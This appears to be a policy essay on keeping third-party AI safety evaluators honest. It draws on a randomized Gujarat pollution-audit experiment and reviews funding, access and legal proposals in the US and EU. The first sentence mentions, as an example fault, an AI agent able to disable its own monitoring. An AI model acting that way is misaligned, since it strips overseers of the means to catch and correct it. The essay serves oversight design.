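Sometimes only the evaluator will know how to quickly fix a dangerous fault, such as an AI agent's ability to disable its own monitoring. The evaluator should then help rather than withhold the solution to protect its independence. It should record what it recommended and who did the work, and someone else should assess the repair.

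## Changing who selects, pays and admits the evaluator

Even if an evaluator takes no money from a developer and never recommends a repair that it will later judge, the developer can still invite a more lenient evaluator next time. Bans on consulting don't prevent this, so the evaluator still has a strong reason to soften its findings.

The Indian state of Gujarat had strict rules for environmental auditors but still let each factory choose and pay its own. Since 1996, many factories there have had to commission a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and the state's Pollution Control Board could bar it for filing a false report. Even so, the Board, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the results were unreliable.

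### An experiment with assigned auditors

An auditor in Gujarat visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took pollution readings, recommended improvements and sent a report to the plant and the Board. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings.

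Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups probably came from the reform.

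The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited this class of plant themselves.
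- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare how truthful the auditors were in each group.

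| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| How far auditors overstated the share of readings within legal limits | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Dust readings that auditors reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the colleges found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, the colleges found that 56 per cent of readings were within the limits, but the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. Many auditors seem to have written down a number slightly below the limit, which would attract less attention than a very low one. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but dust readings still clustered just under the limit, which shows that some false reports continued.

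Some firms worked in both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system. Auditors who misreported for a client that had chosen them reported more truthfully when somebody else assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

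About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this gap came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Those readings were probably real, since the same plants had long records of violations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they risked the harshest action from the Board. When the Board found a plant emitting more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, fewer than 10 per cent were that severe. Truthful audits seem to have reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to act on them.

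The auditors in the experiment became much more truthful even though they still had to recommend improvements. This suggests that an assessor can advise a company and report on it honestly if the company doesn't control the assessor's selection or pay. But the researchers never varied the advice, and an auditor measuring chimney smoke doesn't have to judge its own recommendations, whereas an evaluator of a safety framework might.

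### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the package as a whole because they had too few plants to test each part separately. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fee, the repeat readings or the bonus.

Auditors in the new system reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus made a difference, although something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently had a surprise check at one plant under the old system also became more accurate at other plants under that system, perhaps because they now expected more checks.

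The parts of the reform probably also depend on each other, so copying only the cheapest one might achieve very little. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant will look for a lenient one. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks could keep the fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe.

### Why AI is harder to audit than a chimney

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. These groups also specialise in different risks, and if only one can competently test for a particular biological danger, the evaluator for that test cannot be chosen at random.

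Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because two laboratories that sample the same pipe should get similar results, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. AI evaluators often use different scoring rules and assume different attackers, and many never state what result would count as a failure. Brundage and colleagues write that small differences in the version of a model or the way a tester runs it can change the result substantially. If a second evaluator gives a model a worse score, the first may have been lenient, or the two may have run different tests.

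The misreporting in Gujarat was also crude. An auditor who invents a number knows it is false, so surprise checks and a bonus for accuracy give the auditor a good reason to stop. These measures would do less to correct an AI evaluator's sympathy for a developer if the evaluator is unaware of it, and that sympathy could still grow after a random assignment.

Assigning auditors at random each year might also waste what they have learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where a client's affairs take a lot of work to learn. This probably applies to a frontier developer, whose monitoring and training systems take an outsider weeks to understand.

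### A common fund that picks and pays

In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators on behalf of the whole industry. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels of the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, move evaluators between companies after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

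The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would help start the fund and provide the first money. This makes the fund easier to launch, but companies that contribute voluntarily can stop if they dislike the results. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Board's first six years, but the Board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

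*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues for a compulsory fee, like those that fund oversight of US company auditors. Evaluators would bid for each assignment with a plan of what they would test and what evidence they would need. A committee would choose among the qualified bidders, by rotation or competition. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators also couldn't sell advice or repairs to companies they assess.

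In this scheme, the fund pays an evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds. The paper rules out paying more for finding more failures because that would reward exaggeration. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy rewarded neither leniency nor exaggeration, but it needed a trustworthy second reading for comparison. If AI evaluators earned more for agreeing with each other, they might all settle on the least controversial answer.

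Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, and by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't yet recommend any of these payment models because there is so little evidence on how well each one works.

A common fund would help most with evaluators like Accenture, which developers pay directly. It would barely change METR's position, because METR already refuses developers' money and would still need each company's permission to enter. The committee's power to assign evaluators would matter much more for METR, but only if companies had to admit whoever the committee sent.

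Cost is a reasonable objection to these changes, but the fees alone seem affordable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of Gujarat's reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, where most of the benefit would come from preventing accidents that may never happen. Money is likely to be less scarce than the time of the few people inside a developer who can answer an evaluator's questions.

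### Access that a company can't withdraw

Guaranteed access helps an unpaid evaluator more than a common fund does, since in the simple model of an evaluator's temptation it sharply reduces what the evaluator expects to lose by being candid. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats an evaluator as controlling its resources only if a provider can't take them away at will. By that test, free credits from a developer give an evaluator only partial control. In the twelve African evaluation projects studied, evaluators who designed the tests but lacked control of their resources never gained more than partial independence.

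In banking and nuclear power, inspectors have a legal right of entry. For AI, GovAI recommends that developers give evaluators whatever they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers explain any refusal to the evaluators.

But an evaluator also needs a way to appeal when a developer refuses access. Suppose an evaluator asks for six months of monitoring records and the developer offers two weeks' worth. If only the developer can settle the dispute, a right to "necessary" access does little to help the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes an arbitrator who could either order the developer to hand over the records or accept a substitute that the developer offers. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar process when researchers request data from online platforms.

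The paper also proposes letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company then couldn't get a passing grade by withholding records, and the evaluator wouldn't need to give the artificially low scores that Shlegeris considered.

Even a legal duty won't get everyone assessed. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they filed no audit, but in each year of the experiment around three in ten didn't file one, often claiming that the rule didn't apply to them. The researchers' data suggest that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that didn't file. An AI law would need a clear test of which companies it covers and a penalty that the regulator actually imposes.

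Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, while the colleges came unannounced. GovAI lists unannounced assessments as an option for AI. An evaluator that already works inside the company could come close to an unannounced visit by choosing which week's records to examine.

More access brings more risk of leaks, particularly if several evaluators take turns. GovAI suggests vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects and limiting what they can take off site. These measures are sensible, but some also let the developer obstruct the evaluation. A company that vets evaluators could reject a critic and call it a security decision, so someone other than the company should do the vetting.

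### Testing the evaluator's work again

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes setting aside part of the common fund for repeating assessments. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this work. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests on a model. After it has recorded its results, an outside body could choose ten of the tests at random and ask a second evaluator to repeat them. The first evaluator would know in advance that some of its tests would be repeated, but not which ones.

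Companies often change their models while outsiders are still testing them, so the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and its settings for the two results to be comparable. Repeating a test also only catches errors in how it was carried out. If the test measures the wrong thing, both evaluators will get the same misleading answer, so the second evaluator should also spend some time attacking the model using its own methods.

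Reviews like METR's of Anthropic's risk reports may not include a test that a second evaluator could repeat. The second evaluator could instead read the same confidential evidence and write down its verdict before seeing the first evaluator's. Any disagreement would show readers which conclusions depended on one group's judgement, though it wouldn't prove that either group had been lenient with the company.

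The choice of second evaluator matters too. Gujarat's colleges had nothing to gain from the plants they checked, but two AI evaluators that hope to work at the same company next year might both be lenient. A government institute or a university might be a better second evaluator.

### Evaluators who work for the government

Using government evaluators is the simplest way to take selection and payment away from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, making it much larger than METR or Apollo Research. Its US counterpart, CAISI, has far fewer resources.

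Ministers could put pressure on a government evaluator just as a developer could. A government that wants a company to build data centres in its country may not want a report that the company's model is dangerous, while a government in a dispute with a company may be too eager for one. Governments also often can't match the salaries that AI companies pay. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests it may be wise to shield the body that approves evaluators from political changes, funding restrictions and public-sector salary caps. That body needn't be part of the government. For example, a nonprofit called ABET has long accredited US engineering degrees.

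Smaller countries may also end up depending on other governments instead of companies. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and translated material into Kiswahili, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record of the institute running the models.

Another worry is that compulsion will make companies less helpful. A developer that has to admit an evaluator may have its lawyers answer questions that an engineer would once have answered informally. The nuclear industry's peer reviewers made a similar argument for keeping their reviews private. Some of this loss seems likely, and a law can't make an engineer volunteer that the evaluator has overlooked something. But developers could still invite advisers of their own choice, as long as those visits didn't replace the compulsory assessment, which someone else would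 carry out.

### Laws that require an assessment

A legislature can require companies to undergo an assessment, or it can approve evaluators without requiring companies to use them. Most of the new US state laws take the second approach or do less.

The main exception is Illinois, where a law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

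The developer hires the auditor and may pay it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other and that the fee can't depend on the result. A developer can no longer avoid being audited, but it can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. This is much closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

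The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

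The Senate's text doesn't expressly ban an auditor from advising the company or define "financial interest". McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reads the bill as allowing no financial interest except payment for the audit, which might exclude a firm that also sells the company consulting. Unpaid advice looks permissible either way, even on the company's safety framework. The auditor would then be reviewing its own advice only to a limited extent, because it would mainly be checking compliance. Auditors must also make recommendations when they find serious departures from the law, and could return the following year to check on those recommendations.

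California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no company has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. These laws could help a company or a customer tell a serious evaluator from a bad one, but they don't give evaluators access to developers.

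Connecticut will approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This incentive should persuade more companies to take part, but it also gives them more reason to look for an evaluator likely to pass them.

New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier frontier AI law require even less. Under both, large developers must describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment, not a duty to have an audit.

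The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. The Code also makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. That exception is hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators, but a company might find none willing to do the work because it offers poor access.

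| Measure | Must the company have an assessment? | Who selects and pays | Access | Ties through advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No express ban in the Senate's text |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an assessment | No duty to admit an evaluator | Evaluators must show independence to earn the designation |
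| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it uses outside assessors | Left to the developer's own policy | Left to the developer's own policy |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, if they can find a qualified evaluator | The developer finds the evaluator | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Evaluators must be independent |

### Proposals in Congress

Proposed federal legislation would make assessments more frequent. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Licensing would keep out unqualified evaluators but wouldn't by itself stop a developer from choosing the most agreeable licensed one.

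The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would also use licensed evaluators and would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might attract more people to a small profession, but it would remove one of the pressures that DeFond and colleagues thought kept financial auditors honest.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. An unfavourable assessment could then have consequences, as it did for the dirtiest plants in Gujarat. The MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

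The SAFE AI Act draft would change selection and access the most, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A developer presumably couldn't remove them after a harsh report, as Anthropic or OpenAI could with METR's staff. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and the government would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists. Its evaluators would also work beside the company's engineers, who would probably ask them how to fix the problems they found. The law would still need to specify whether the evaluators may answer and, if they do, who should assess the fix.
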